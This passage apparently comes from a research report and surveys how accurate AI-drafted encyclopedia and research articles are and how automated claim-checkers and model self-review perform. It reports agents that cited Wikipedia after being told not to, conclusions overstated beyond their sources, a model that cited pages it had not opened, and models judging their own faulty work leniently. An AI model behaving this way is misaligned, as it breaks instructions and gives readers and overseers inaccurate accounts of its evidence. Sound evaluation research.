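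Collecting more material may have created new errors. When the editors preferred the simpler system, they often gave STORM lower marks for verifiability. Shao and colleagues traced this to articles that linked facts that no source had linked. One editor objected that the article on Typhoon Hinnamnor included American opinion polls and a link to climate change that the source hadn't made. Each fact in such a passage may be accurate, so a checker has to verify the link as well. Seven of the ten editors also found the articles' tone emotional or not neutral, but all ten thought STORM would help them prepare to write an article.

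*Into the Unknown Unknowns* (2024) introduces Co-STORM, a successor to STORM that lets a person watch the agents' conversation and join in. This is a sensible place for human help, since a question from someone who knows the subject can prevent an omission that would be hard to find later. In tests with people, Co-STORM was better than a search engine or a chatbot at bringing up things they hadn't known to ask about. But the tests looked at learning and mental effort, and didn't measure whether articles written this way contain fewer errors.

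### WikiCrow against Wikipedia

WikiCrow, also from FutureHouse, used PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles on human genes. PaperQA2 wrote separate sections on a gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance. GPT-4-Turbo wrote an overview, and a script joined the parts. An article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 on average.

Skarlinski and colleagues generated articles on 240 genes that already had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub. They drew statements from the generated and Wikipedia articles, formatted them identically and shuffled them. Four outside experts, who did not know where each statement came from, judged whether it had a citation and whether the citation supported it. They graded 375 statements, of which 340 were usable.

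The experts found that 83.0% of WikiCrow's 171 usable statements had a citation that supported them, compared with 61.5% of Wikipedia's 169. Citations failed to support 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. The remaining 3.5% and 13.6% had no citation. WikiCrow's 13.5% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

FutureHouse describes WikiCrow's articles as more accurate than Wikipedia's, but the experts were told to judge only whether the cited source supported a statement, not whether the statement was true. A correct sentence that linked to a large database instead of the relevant entry counted as unsupported. The researchers later classified the failures themselves. They attributed 12 of WikiCrow's 23 to faulty reasoning, such as contradicting the source or going beyond it, and most of the others to misplaced or overly broad citations. Wikipedia had 26 reasoning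 errors among its 42 failures. WikiCrow therefore still had a lower error rate when only reasoning errors were counted, at about 7% of statements compared with 15% for Wikipedia.

These rates are per statement, not per claim. A statement could contain several sentences, and it failed if any of them was unsupported. If the failures were independent, then by the page-error formula only about one in eighteen articles with 20 such statements would contain no unsupported ones. The experts gave the same verdict on 31 of 40 statements that more than one of them graded.

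Gene articles are specialist pages, so the comparison is weak evidence about Wikipedia as a whole. It did show that in one narrow field, with scientific papers as sources, an agent could support its statements better than the existing articles did. It also suggested that agents could be useful for writing about genes with little or no text on Wikipedia, since only 3,639 of the 19,255 human protein-coding genes had an article beyond a stub.

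### The Wiki Live Challenge

*Wiki Live Challenge* compares agents with a much higher standard, Wikipedia's Good Articles, which volunteer reviewers approve using formal quality criteria. Its researchers found 304 Good Articles created between March and December 2025 and chose 100, favouring those with many references and a detailed structure. Models were unlikely to have seen such recent articles in training.

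In mid-December 2025, the researchers had 11 systems write articles on the same topics. To measure writing quality, they had Google's Gemini-2.5-pro compare each agent's article with the Wikipedia article and pick a winner on 39 criteria for clarity, neutrality and breadth. An agent's writing score is the percentage of these comparisons it won.

Another model, Gemini-2.5-flash, did the factual scoring. It extracted the facts from each Wikipedia article and checked how many the agent's article contained. It also compared the agent's article with the web pages it cited, and counted the statements that contradicted either the cited page or the Wikipedia article. Every figure below therefore comes from a model judge.

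| System | Writing contests won | Wikipedia facts covered | Statements supported by cited page | Contradicting cited page | Contradicting Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro Deep Research | 58.3% | 28.8% | 67.0% | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 53.6% | 21.0% | 67.6% | 3.1% | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro Deep Research | 35.2% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.1% | 25.1% | 57.4% | 4.0% | 9.1% |
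| Grok Deep Search | 28.4% | 20.7% | 60.6% | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.4% | 29.2% | 28.3% | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 25.2% | 22.2% | 61.4% | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 20.7% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 2.9% | 24.7% |
| Doubao Deep Research | 19.1% | 23.0% | 37.1% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 15.1% | 22.7% | not scored | not scored | 9.9% |
| Deep Researcher | 2.3% | 5.6% | not scored | not scored | 10.0% |

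A statement could fail the support check without misrepresenting its source. With GPT-5, about 3% of statements contradicted the cited page, while roughly 29% were neither supported nor contradicted. Some of these cited a page the checker couldn't open, such as one behind a paywall, and others had the citation in the wrong place. GPT-4.1's support score was only 7.3% because it rarely cited anything, which also left few citations for it to contradict. The researchers treat the support score as supplementary for these reasons. It is better evidence of how much a reader can verify than of how much is false.

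Every system included less than a third of the Wikipedia facts. In an article on parasitic ants, the agents covered the general definitions but missed technical terms and exact figures, such as the number of genes. The low coverage is partly due to scope, since a good short entry would also leave out most of the facts in a long one, but readers often look up exact figures.

The judge rated two systems' writing above the human authors' more often than not. People who repeated its decisions for ten pairs of articles agreed with it on 83.6% of 390 contests. That is good agreement, but a judge that is wrong one time in six could easily produce a lead of a few points. The top system is also from the judge's model family, and models sometimes favour text like their own, as a later section explains. The win rates therefore don't show that agents had caught up with Good Articles, and the coverage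 scores suggest they hadn't.

Some agents had also read the Wikipedia articles they were competing with, although they were instructed not to use Wikipedia. A third of Perplexity's statements cited the target article, as did 23% of Gemini-3-pro's. The researchers excluded these statements when measuring coverage. Blocking access to Wikipedia would have been safer than relying on an instruction.

### Audits by people

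People rarely count the errors in agents' long reports, because the work is slow and needs experts. An exception is the audit of Kosmos, an agent system that analyses a dataset and reads about 1,500 papers before writing up its findings. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to verify 102 statements from three reports by repeating the analysis or searching the literature. The scientists didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so the audit tested whether the statements were true, not just whether the citations supported them.

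The scientists confirmed 79.4% of the statements. They confirmed 85.5% of those based on data analysis (47 of 55) and 82.1% of those from the literature (23 of 28), but only 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation (11 of 19). With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but three reports that the developer chose as representative can't establish a general rate. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an independent test on radiation biology, found mixed results. Of three hypotheses, one led to a gene that remained significant under statistical testing, while another produced a 12-gene signature that was only modestly effective and missed the researchers' threshold for a discovery.

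A close reading can find faults that a count of claims would miss. For *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers asked Claude to choose the most relevant papers and write a 1,500-word review of them. The review seemed competent at first, but when they read it closely, they found that it engaged only superficially with the papers.

Expert judgements are also less reliable than they may appear. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists checked important and risky claims from agents' reports on their own fields. They were right on only 60.8% of the test claims for which the researchers already had trusted answers. The claims were difficult and the experts had limited time, so the figure doesn't apply to simple dates and names. But one expert's verdict on a complicated claim is not reliable enough to serve as ground truth, and the audits of WikiCrow and Kosmos both depend on such verdicts.

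### Lost citations and overstated conclusions

Agents that share the drafting can also introduce errors when they pass notes to one another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three leading open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each has searchers that summarise web pages, researchers that turn the summaries into notes and an orchestrator that assembles the report. The study compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. A sentence failed if the material didn't fully support it, or if the agent had lost or omitted the necessary citations.

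Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of the sentences in such summaries had a mistake. AI-Q's searchers summarised all the results of a search together, and 62.0% of their sentences failed. The failure rate for the researchers was 70.8% in AI-Q, 46.6% in MS-Agent and 50.0% in TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit runs on a small model, and its orchestrator had a failure rate of 92.5%. Model quality also affects these rates, so the number of documents doesn't explain all the differences between agents.

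Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its notes didn't fully support, and the rest were citation mistakes. They then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original source passages in place of the researchers' notes. The share of sentences with adequate citations rose by five percentage points, with no loss of quality. The judge in this study was the model gpt-5-mini, whose verdicts matched those of human annotators on 38 of 50 sentences.

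Singha Roy and colleagues studied the conclusions of reports, where overstatement does the most damage. For each main conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then graded the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A grade of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially stronger than the evidence.

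On four sets of research questions, between 23% and 32% of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored 3 or more. The range was 45–60% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates apply to about seven conclusions per report and don't cover its ordinary factual sentences. The problem may begin with how the models read their sources. Luna, one of the GPT-5.6 models, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

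### Comparing the figures

Every row in this table except the Wikipedia one covers text that agents drafted. The failure rate is the share of items the grader did not accept.

| Source | Date | Writer | Unit | Failure rate | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Feb 2024 | STORM with GPT-4 | Sentence | 15.2% not supported by citation | Mistral 7B |
| Skarlinski and colleagues | Sep 2024 | WikiCrow with GPT-4-Turbo | Statement of one or more sentences | 13.5% cited but unsupported, 3.5% uncited | Four experts |
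| Skarlinski and colleagues | Sep 2024 | Wikipedia's volunteers | Statement of one or more sentences | 24.9% cited but unsupported, 13.6% uncited | Four experts |
| Mitchener and colleagues | Nov 2025 | Kosmos, models not named | Statement | 20.6% not confirmed | Expert scientists |
| *Wiki Live Challenge* | Feb 2026 | Nine systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-pro | Extracted statement | 32–93% not supported by cited page | Gemini-2.5-flash |
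| Hirsch and colleagues | Aug 2026 | Orchestrators of three open systems | Sentence | 17–93% unsupported by input or badly cited | gpt-5-mini |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Oct 2026 | GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini and two open systems | Main conclusion | 23–93% materially overstated | Model judge |

Only the WikiCrow and Wikipedia rows are directly comparable, because the same people graded both under the same rules. The Kosmos row measures whether statements are true, while the WikiCrow and Wikipedia rows measure whether a cited source supports them. In the model-graded rows, a failure can be an unreachable page, a missing citation or an overstated conclusion, so the higher numbers for 2026 don't mean agents have become worse since 2024.

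Measurements of much the same product can differ widely. In the Wiki Live Challenge, 57% of the statements written by OpenAI's Deep Research were supported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark that put citation accuracy at 78% for Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a benchmark on which the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. Because the tasks and scoring rules differ, a project that wants to know its own error rate will have to sample its own pages. For the newest models in the table, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the only figures come from a model judge.

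## Checking claims against their sources

A checking agent goes through an article one claim at a time before publication, so that the team can repair errors before anyone reads them. The details vary between systems, but most follow roughly this procedure:

1. Split the text into claims and keep each claim's citation.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing words like "it" and "then" with a name or a date.
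3. Open the cited source and find the passage that bears on the claim.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim or contradicts it. If it does neither, the verdict is "not found".
5. Keep supported claims and revise contradicted ones to match the source. If a claim is not found, cite another source that supports it. If there isn't one, narrow the claim to fit the evidence or delete it.
6. Check every revised claim again.

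### A worked paragraph

Suppose an agent has drafted this paragraph about an invented bridge: "The Marrow Bridge opened in June 1932 and carries two railway lines. It was then the longest steel arch in the country. Engineers closed it in 1987 because of cracks in the deck." The three sentences cite a railway company's history, a newspaper and an inspection report.

| Claim with context restored | Content of the cited source | Verdict | Action |
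|---|---|---|---|
| The Marrow Bridge opened in June 1932 | Opening on 4 June 1932 | Supported | Keep |
| The Marrow Bridge carries two railway lines | Nothing about the number of lines | Not found | Cite a network map that shows two |
| In June 1932 the Marrow Bridge was the country's longest steel arch | Longest steel arch in the north | Not found | Narrow to "in the north" |
| Engineers closed the Marrow Bridge in 1987 | Closure in 1978 | Contradicted | Change to 1978 |
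| Cracks in the deck were the reason for the closure | No reason for the closure | Not found | Delete, since no other source gives a reason |

The paragraph now reads: "The Marrow Bridge opened in June 1932 and carries two railway lines. It was then the longest steel arch in the north. Engineers closed it in 1978."

The claim about the longest arch is the hardest to judge, because the source supports only part of it. Partial support is common. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back their medical claims with exact quotations. For most models, the quotations gave nearly all claims at least partial support, but the share with full support ranged from 34% to 79%. In some claims, a source's "should" became "must", or advice for diabetic patients became advice for everyone. A model graded the support, though it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases.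 An operator has to decide in advance whether partial support is enough, because the measured error rate depends heavily on that choice.

### Where the steps go wrong

Any claim that the agent loses while splitting the text goes unchecked. In the evaluation of *GANDR* (2026), which checks legal answers, two law-trained annotators judged only the claims the system extracted, so their results don't cover any it dropped. Splitting the text more finely isn't necessarily better. In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks citations to particular pages of a document. When they broke its claims into smaller facts, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, apparently because small mistakes about individual facts added up.

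The agent may also fail to find the right passage. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a checker for spoken legal and clinical claims. On 141 test claims, it wrongly answered "not covered" 23 times, and 13 of those mistakes followed a failed search. The checker worked best when it restated the claim and quoted the relevant passage before giving a verdict, making 5 serious errors compared with 13 when asked for the verdict directly. Most of those 13 errors were true claims that it called false, often because they contained a negation such as "can't".

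A source can contain the same number as a claim without supporting the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compared numbers in papers written by AI research agents with the agents' own result files. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files but as a different quantity, such as a standard deviation that the paper presented as a mean. A program that only searched for the number would have accepted 87–95% of the unsupported ones. Similarly, an inspection report might contain the year given in a claim, 1987, but only as the year of a repaint.

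Repairs can also do damage. In the pipeline from *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), one agent chooses whether to revise an unsupported sentence, replace its citation or remove it. Qian and colleagues use fixed rules instead. Their system judges a claim only against the cited page, but can use nearby pages to find a better citation. If the page's image and its extracted text clearly conflict, the system keeps the claim and flags it. On a test set with planted errors, these rules raised the share of correct citations from 34% to between 87% and 90%, but the system also lost about 8% of the correct claims.

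### From FActScore to the checkers of 2026

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a model-written biography into short factual claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims with web searches instead. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked the same biographical claims against both Wikipedia and the web, and found that Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. A claim marked "not found" may therefore have support in a source that the checker did not search.

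Because a model could score well by saying very little, SAFE also counts supported claims up to a target K. If S claims are supported and N are not, then

precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = min(S/K, 1)

When K is 64, an article with 64 supported claims gets full recall, whether or not they are the claims a reader needs. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* also found that repeated and irrelevant claims inflated scores because they counted as supported.

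Later work made checkers cheaper to run. MiniCheck (2024) showed that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at comparing a claim with a document. In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combines two of these with a general-purpose model and counts a contradiction only when two of the three agree. It scored 79.51 on a public test, effectively tied with the best published single model at 79.45. The score averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Hobbs and Hinson tested their own system, but people had labelled the test claims.

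For a large reference work, checking every claim may still cost too much. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), an encyclopedia written from a model's memory, instead audits a sample of 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. Its checker searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so an article's wording can't influence which evidence the checker finds.

### Missed errors and false alarms

This table gives separate figures for a checker's two kinds of mistakes because they have different consequences. Missed errors are the share of unsupported claims that the checker passed, and false alarms are the share of supported claims that it flagged.

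| Source | Checker | Material | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and Hinson | Two decision models, each used alone | 29,320 claims from 11 datasets | about 33% | about 11% |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 211 numbers in agent-written papers | 36% | about 5% |
| Qian and colleagues | AtomCite with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,359 claims with suspect page citations | 1.4–2.7% | 5.4–12.3% |

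AtomCite's low rates come from an easier task and an unusual sample. Its checker knows which page to read, and most of the errors were claims attached to the wrong page. Human annotators reviewed only claims where at least one version of the checker disagreed with an automatic error label, plus a spot-check of 50 others. If a supported claim was mislabeled as an error and every version flagged it too, the wrong label probably stayed in the data, so the true false-alarm rate could be higher. All the errors AtomCite missed were partially supported claims.

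The other two rows are closer to checking an article, and in both, about a third of unsupported claims went undetected. The numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested were especially hard to check because the right figure and the wrong one were often in the same folder.

Many studies report only how often a checker agrees with people, which can be misleading when most claims are sound. *EJAI* (2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra, with four researchers who worked in pairs to label 185 claims. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers 90.0% of the time and Astra 85.1%, while the researchers agreed with one another 88.6% of the time. These figures may not show which model is the better checker, because only 9.5% of the researchers' labels were "unsupported". A program that approved every claim would have agreed with about 90.5% of the labels, more than either model did. GPT-4o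 flagged 3.8% of the claims and Astra 13.5%, so GPT-4o was more lenient than the researchers and Astra was stricter.

Other recent models also differ in strictness. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with a human annotator on 85.0% of 2,203 claims and was the stricter of the two in 65% of the disagreements. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast was too lenient when compared with one annotator's labels for 102 claims. It missed 14 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 6 supported ones.

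The choice of checker can therefore change a project's apparent error rate. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% as unsupported, a general-purpose model flagged 11.0%, and both flagged 8.7%. An operator who switches checkers should have people label a sample again before concluding that the encyclopedia has become better or worse.

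### How many flags are right

Even a fairly good checker can flag more correct claims than wrong ones, because a draft usually contains far more correct claims. Suppose 50 of a draft's 1,000 claims are wrong, and the checker catches 80% of the wrong claims but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It would then flag 40 wrong claims and about 48 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
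| Wrong claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right claims | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 87.5 | 912.5 | 1,000 |

The checker flags about 88 claims, and only 46% of those flags are correct. It passes about 913 claims, of which 10 (1.1%) are wrong.

In general, let e be the share of claims that are wrong, d the share of wrong claims that the checker catches, and f the share of right claims that it falsely flags. Then

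share of flags that are correct = ed / (ed + (1 − e)f)

error rate among passed claims = e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

The flags become less reliable as drafts improve. With 10 wrong claims instead of 50, the same checker would raise about 58 flags, 8 of them correct. A reviewer who finds that six flags in seven are false may soon stop reading them carefully.

At the rates Hobbs and Hinson measured for single decision models, such a model would raise about 138 flags on the original draft, and a quarter of them would be correct. Of the claims it passed, 1.9% would be wrong.

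The checking is still worthwhile. If people resolve every flag correctly, the draft's error rate falls from 5% to 1%. By the earlier page-error formula, the share of 150-claim articles with no errors would rise from 0.05% to 22%. But if software deletes everything the checker flags, it will remove more correct claims than incorrect ones.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) found almost the same proportion of correct flags in practice. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines without looking at the guidelines, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked the answers against them. The researchers manually audited all 606 flags from the first round of checking. Of these, 284 (47%) identified real errors, 235 were the checker's mistakes, and 87 came from differences between sources or between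 versions of a guideline.

In the same study, the system rewrote the claims it had flagged and checked them again. This removed most of the genuine errors it had flagged, but the rewriting introduced 35% of the genuine errors that the researchers found in the final answers. A practising doctor reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. From this review, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, though with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 6.7%.

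Running a checker several times finds more errors, but each run also adds false alarms. In the heart study, a single run caught 36–41% of the known genuine errors, while three runs together caught 71–80%.

### Leader, supporter and sceptic

*CWF* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that writes popular science articles for children, teenagers and adults. Three agents debate each claim, which is meant to catch errors introduced when the framework simplifies the science.

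A leader agent judges the claim first. If it accepts the claim, a sceptic looks for weaknesses and then a supporter replies. If the leader is unsure or rejects the claim, the supporter goes first and looks for evidence or an explanation the leader may have missed. All three can search for sources. The leader then gives a new judgment, and the debate continues until everyone agrees or three rounds have passed.

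Each agent rates a claim from −1 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). A formula combines these ratings with the evidence into a confidence score from 0 to 5, and another agent rewrites claims with low scores. The formula gives every piece of retrieved evidence the maximum confidence of 5, so it doesn't discount unreliable web pages, although the agents can argue about what a page shows.

Fu and colleagues had 90 readers, 30 from each age group, rate how well articles from six versions of the system suited them. The average rating was 3.79 out of 5 without fact-checking and 3.74 with it, perhaps because the corrections made the text denser. The questionnaire also asked whether an article seemed credible, but the answers don't show whether it was accurate.

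The factual scores came from models. Fact-checking raised average accuracy from 3.84 to 4.17 out of 5, but the score used the same confidence mechanism that had selected claims for revision, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. On SAFE, a more independent test, unsupported claims fell from 27.0 to 17.9 per article and supported claims rose from 36.9 to 45.8. About 28% of the claims in the checked articles were still unsupported.

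The best evidence for the debate comes from a test on claims adapted from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with known labels. With the debate, the system's average confidence was 4.21 for supported claims and 1.33 for unsupported ones. Without it, the averages were 3.95 and 1.62, so the debate helped separate the two groups. However, these averages don't show how many individual claims the system got wrong.

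*Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) found no clear benefit from using a team of agents with a separate verifier instead of an agent that criticised its own work. The rates of unsupported claims were 21.7% for the team and 25.9% for the self-critical agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance with fewer than 40 reports on each side. Debate also uses more tokens. The leader-supporter-sceptic system used about 53,000 in its token comparison, while SAFE used about 15,000.

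Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the debate can't correct an error if misleading evidence convinces all three agents. They also warn that the system may weaken or remove a true claim when it can't find evidence for it.

### What the procedure cannot find

The procedure doesn't check for omissions, so the corrected paragraph about the Marrow Bridge would pass even if the bridge had collapsed in 1951 and the paragraph didn't mention it. To detect omissions, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared agents' answers with published systematic reviews of medical evidence. It measured how many of an agent's facts were right and how many of the review's facts the agent had included. This works well when experts have already written a thorough review, but an encyclopedia often needs entries on subjects without one.

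The procedure can't detect misleading emphasis either. An article might have nine accurate sentences about one successful trial of a medicine and half a sentence about three failed ones. Every claim would pass, but readers would get the wrong impression. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives agents written guidance based on human fact-checkers' skills, including how to spot cherry-picking and missing context. To apply this guidance, an agent has to read the whole article and other work on the subject, rather than only check each claim against its citation.

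A checker will also approve a false claim if the source contains the same error. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an assistant that searched an archive for documents from 1920. It reported that there were exactly 20, the number of results displayed, although 4,772 documents matched. Three models rejected the answer when the search output clearly stated that more results existed. A checker given only the 20 entries would have had no reason to object.

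Machine-written sources can make an error look well supported. If a website's agent copies a wrong date from an encyclopedia, and the encyclopedia's agent later cites that website, the date appears to have two sources but has only one. GauntletScore is designed to avoid this by counting evidence with a shared origin once. This works only if it detects the shared origin, and a rewritten web page may not show where its facts came from.

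If a source is behind a paywall or its link is dead, the checker can't tell whether it supports the claim. Scanned pages cause similar problems. When Qian and colleagues gave their system only the text extracted by software from page images, it wrongly flagged 44–49% of the supported claims. A separate "could not read" verdict helps prevent editors from mistaking a technical failure for missing support and deleting the claim.

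The checker may also overlook the same things as the writer, and two articles can contradict each other even though each matches its own sources. These two weaknesses need different remedies.

### The contrast with mathematics

Mathematical claims can sometimes be checked much more conclusively. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is even by definition. Once someone has written this proof in Lean, the program can check it without searching for sources or judging what a sentence probably means.

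People still have to check that the formal statement matches the sentence in the article. If an article makes a claim about all whole numbers but the formal version covers only positive ones, the article can be wrong even if the proof is correct. The same kind of mismatch occurred with the newspaper that supported "longest in the north" but not "longest in the country".

Most encyclopedia claims, such as the year a bridge opened, cannot be proved from axioms and have to rest on evidence. Even an article about a formally proved theorem needs ordinary sources for who proved it first and when. Fixed rules can still help check some of these claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that approves a number when both the number and the words around it match entries in a result file. Human annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it approved, but it could approve only about a quarter of all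 the numbers. Most of the others were also correct, so failing this test was not a good reason to delete a number.

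## When models judge their own work or each other's

A second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. The model that wrote a text can review it in the same session or in a fresh one, or a different model can review it. None of these arrangements gives the reviewer new evidence, and the main risk is correlated errors, meaning errors that two models tend to share.

### How often two checkers miss the same error

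Suppose a draft contains 100 wrong claims, and each of two checkers misses 20% of them. If their misses are independent, the second checker catches 80% of the 20 errors that got past the first, and 4 remain. But an error that one checker misses is often hard for the other too. If the second checker misses 60% of what the first one missed, 12 errors remain. In general,

share missed by both = (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses)

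Each checker misses 20% of errors overall in both cases, so a project can detect the difference only by testing both checkers on the same errors.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested two models on 150 errors planted in 30 Korean texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the texts, found 56 errors in a fresh session, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54.

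The dependence between the reviewers also makes an estimate of the remaining errors too low if it is based on their overlap. A standard method that assumes independent searches puts the total at 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. The reviewers had found 85 between them, so an editor would expect about 17 more, but 65 remained.

### Rereading in the same session

Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their attempts sometimes made the answers worse. Song (2026) recounts this finding in *Cross-Context Review*.

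Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct themselves because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. Tsui put the same wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and left everything else unchanged. Let E be the share of problems a model goes on to get right when the error comes from the user, and I the share when the error is in its own reply. Then

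self-correction blind spot = 1 − I/E

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when the errors are its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

None of the 14 models was a reasoning model, one that writes out a long series of steps before it answers. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small and sometimes negative. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because examples for reasoning models are full of words like "wait" and "however", which signal that the text is reconsidering what came before. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot of ordinary models by 89.3% on average. Training one small model on 5,306 examples from a reasoning dataset cut its blind spot by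 76.0%. But every test item contained an error, so these results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model change a correct answer.

Inserted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui showed models their own natural mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. So where a mistake appears in the conversation explains some of the misses, but not most of them.

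Reasoning models are still more lenient when they grade their work in the session that produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write software patches and rate them from 0 to 10, and compared the ratings with test results. When models rated the patches in a new conversation, a working patch outscored a faulty one about 99% of the time. When a model rated its patch in the same reply, this fell to 89%, mainly because it rated faulty patches more generously. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently improve the results.

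Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference in that study. The bias came from seeing the patch in the model's own part of the conversation. But labels can affect how models respond to arguments. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read arguments against their answers and changed those answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when the prompt attributed the argument to their own earlier session. An operator would do well to pass on review comments without naming their author.

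### The same model in a fresh session

If a model learned the wrong founding date for a university in training, the date will look right even in a fresh session.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 review the same 30 texts under four conditions. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors the model found with the share of its reported problems that matched a planted error.

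| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that a fresh review beat a single review in the same session. Song withdrew the claim after finding that one run's records might not be unedited model output. Without that run, the difference could easily be due to chance. A fresh review did clearly beat a second review in the same session, but the fresh reviews came out in English and the others in Korean, which may have affected the result. The results support the modest rule that an operator who wants a second review should start a new session for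 it.

None of the reviews found even a third of the planted errors on average. Fresh reviews found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the omissions. A program produced these figures by matching the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked its results by hand.

Song also used fresh sessions to review the paper itself. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables, but none in the reference list. A later session focused on the references found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries. This is a single example, but it suggests giving each fresh session a narrow task.

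A model can favor its own mistakes even when it judges them in a fresh session. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, in fresh sessions and without being told which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. At those odds, a model that accepts 20% of comparable errors from others would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

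A model's errors can also be hard for other models to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check the steps in answers to difficult mathematical problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's answers. Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps correct, whichever model had written them.

### Review by a different model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine kinds of problem. They imagined a model that keeps answering a question until a checker accepts, and measured the benefit as

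gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

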